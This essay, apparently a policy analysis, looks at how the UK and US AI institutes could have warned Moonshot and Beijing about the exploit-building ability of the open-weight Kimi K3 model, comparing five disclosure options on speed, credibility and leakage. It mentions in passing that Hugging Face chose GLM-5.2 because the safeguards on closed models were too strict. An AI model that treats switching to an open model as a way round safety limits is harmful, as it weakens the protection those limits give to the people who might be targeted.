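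Supporters of open weights worry instead that each alarming result will become an argument against publishing any weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* shows how this could happen by arguing that safety reviews mean little unless the government bans dangerous models that fail them, including open-weight ones. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, complained of a "Kimi Panic" and accused leading American labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

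Open models also have benefits. CTV News reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents in July because the safeguards on closed American models were too strict. A rule that kept GLM-5.2 off the internet would have taken away that defence, and losing it might have mattered more to Hugging Face than any extra exploits GLM-5.2 could build.

A finding about one model doesn't have to lead to a general rule. The evaluator can say which ability is the problem and ask for a short delay or a version trained without certain data, as Moonshot later tried with K3.1 Pro. Open-weight supporters have a reason to want such warnings, because if criminals used an open model in a major attack, the political reaction would probably threaten far more releases than a two-week delay to K3 would.

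### Five choices compared

An evaluator can combine these choices, and the order often matters more than which ones it picks.

| Choice | Speed | Credibility to the other side | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Immediate, but outsiders can't act | None, and a later leak would look bad | Lowest |
| Publication | Reaches everyone at once, after official clearance | Outsiders can check it, but it may look like propaganda | Highest, since attackers read it too |
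| Developer first | Fastest way to affect a release | The developer can check against its own model | Low, though the developer may pass it to its government |
| Allies first | Slower with each government added | Better evidence, same doubts about motive | Grows with each recipient |
| Notification | Slow without a working channel | Depends on relations and on whether the recipient can repeat the test | The rival's security services may see it |

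Notifying the other government does badly on speed and only moderately well on the other two criteria. Its main advantage is that a government can make a company wait, while a foreign evaluator can only ask it to. This advantage depends almost entirely on whether the government is willing to use that power.

### What each choice could have done for Kimi K3

The institutes published on Thursday 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights late on Monday 27 July. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington in summer, so an announcement made during the American working day would have reached Beijing on Thursday night or early on Friday. Chinese officials would have had one full working day before the weekend, and then the Monday of the release.

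If the institutes had kept the result secret, they could have spent the four days running more tests and privately warning the operators of important networks. Moonshot would have released the weights on time, and smaller companies, which K3 was most able to attack, would have received no warning.

UK AISI and CAISI chose to publish their assessment. This gave defenders four days' notice, enough to install existing browser patches but not to rebuild a badly protected network. Publication put no visible pressure on Moonshot. The day after the assessment, a group of companies published a letter defending open weights, and its signatories doubled from 25 to 50 within a day, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The signatories included OpenAI and Google. With this much industry support for open weights, it would have been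 a bad time to ask Moonshot to wait.

Telling Moonshot first would have been the quickest way to get a delay, since the company could have postponed the release with a single announcement. It had the weights and could have repeated the public test itself. It could also have started blocking exploit work on its own online service that weekend. But Moonshot had promised a large audience a release date, and the request would have come from one of the governments threatening it with sanctions, so it seems more likely than not that the company would have refused.

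The two institutes were already working together as allies. They could have spent Friday briefing the other governments in their testing network, which would have helped those countries prepare but wouldn't have changed Moonshot's plans. Waiting for every government to comment could easily have used up the four days.

For notification to work, the Chinese foreign ministry, or whichever office received the message, would have had to find the right regulator on Friday. The regulator would then have had to contact Moonshot, decide whether to believe the result and order a delay before Monday night. The incident channel didn't exist yet, and the AI dialogue announced in May was still being planned. This could have worked if somebody senior had taken an interest. Otherwise, officials probably wouldn't have acted on the message before the weights came out.

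A message could have been worth sending even with only a small chance of causing a delay. If, to use invented numbers, it had a 5% chance of producing a two-week delay, it would on average give everyone K3 might be used against about 17 more hours to prepare. The institutes had already decided to publish their conclusions, so sending the same conclusions to Moonshot and Beijing would have leaked nothing. The remaining drawbacks were some diplomatic effort and the risk of offending Beijing.

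For K3, the most sensible course was therefore to tell Moonshot and the Chinese government as soon as the results were solid, ask both for a short delay, and publish without waiting for permission. Sending the message earlier would have helped more than improving its wording. For example, if the institutes had seen K3 complete the simulated attack by Tuesday 21 July, a preliminary warning that day would have roughly doubled the working days available.

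### What would make a warning believable

A suspicious recipient will want to repeat the test, so the sender should state which version of the model it used, whether it had the weights or only online access, how many attempts it made and what limits it set. These details matter even for a public benchmark like ExploitBench, because a Chinese laboratory that got a different score for K3 would need to know whether the set-up caused the difference.

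Running the same test on the sender's own models also helps, because a warning is harder to mistake for a boast if it admits that the sender's models are more capable. UK AISI and CAISI did run this comparison, though Beijing could fairly have asked which American models the averages covered. They could have told Beijing frankly that the best closed models were better at the simulated attack, but that anyone with enough hardware would soon be able to run K3 without a company monitoring its use.

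Keeping the warning separate from trade measures would have been the hardest condition to meet. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and another part of that department was investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot had obtained restricted chips. Bessent, who had spoken in May of a joint protocol on dangerous models, was also threatening sanctions. Sending the warning through the State Department would have helped a little, but officials in Beijing know that both departments answer to the same president.

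Britain might have been a better messenger. It had tested K3 alongside the Americans, and Karson and Koh mention an existing China–UK dialogue on AI, which the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired. Britain would presumably have needed American agreement to pass on joint results. British officials could then have delivered the warning to someone they already knew, and unlike the Americans, they had not accused Moonshot of theft the day before.
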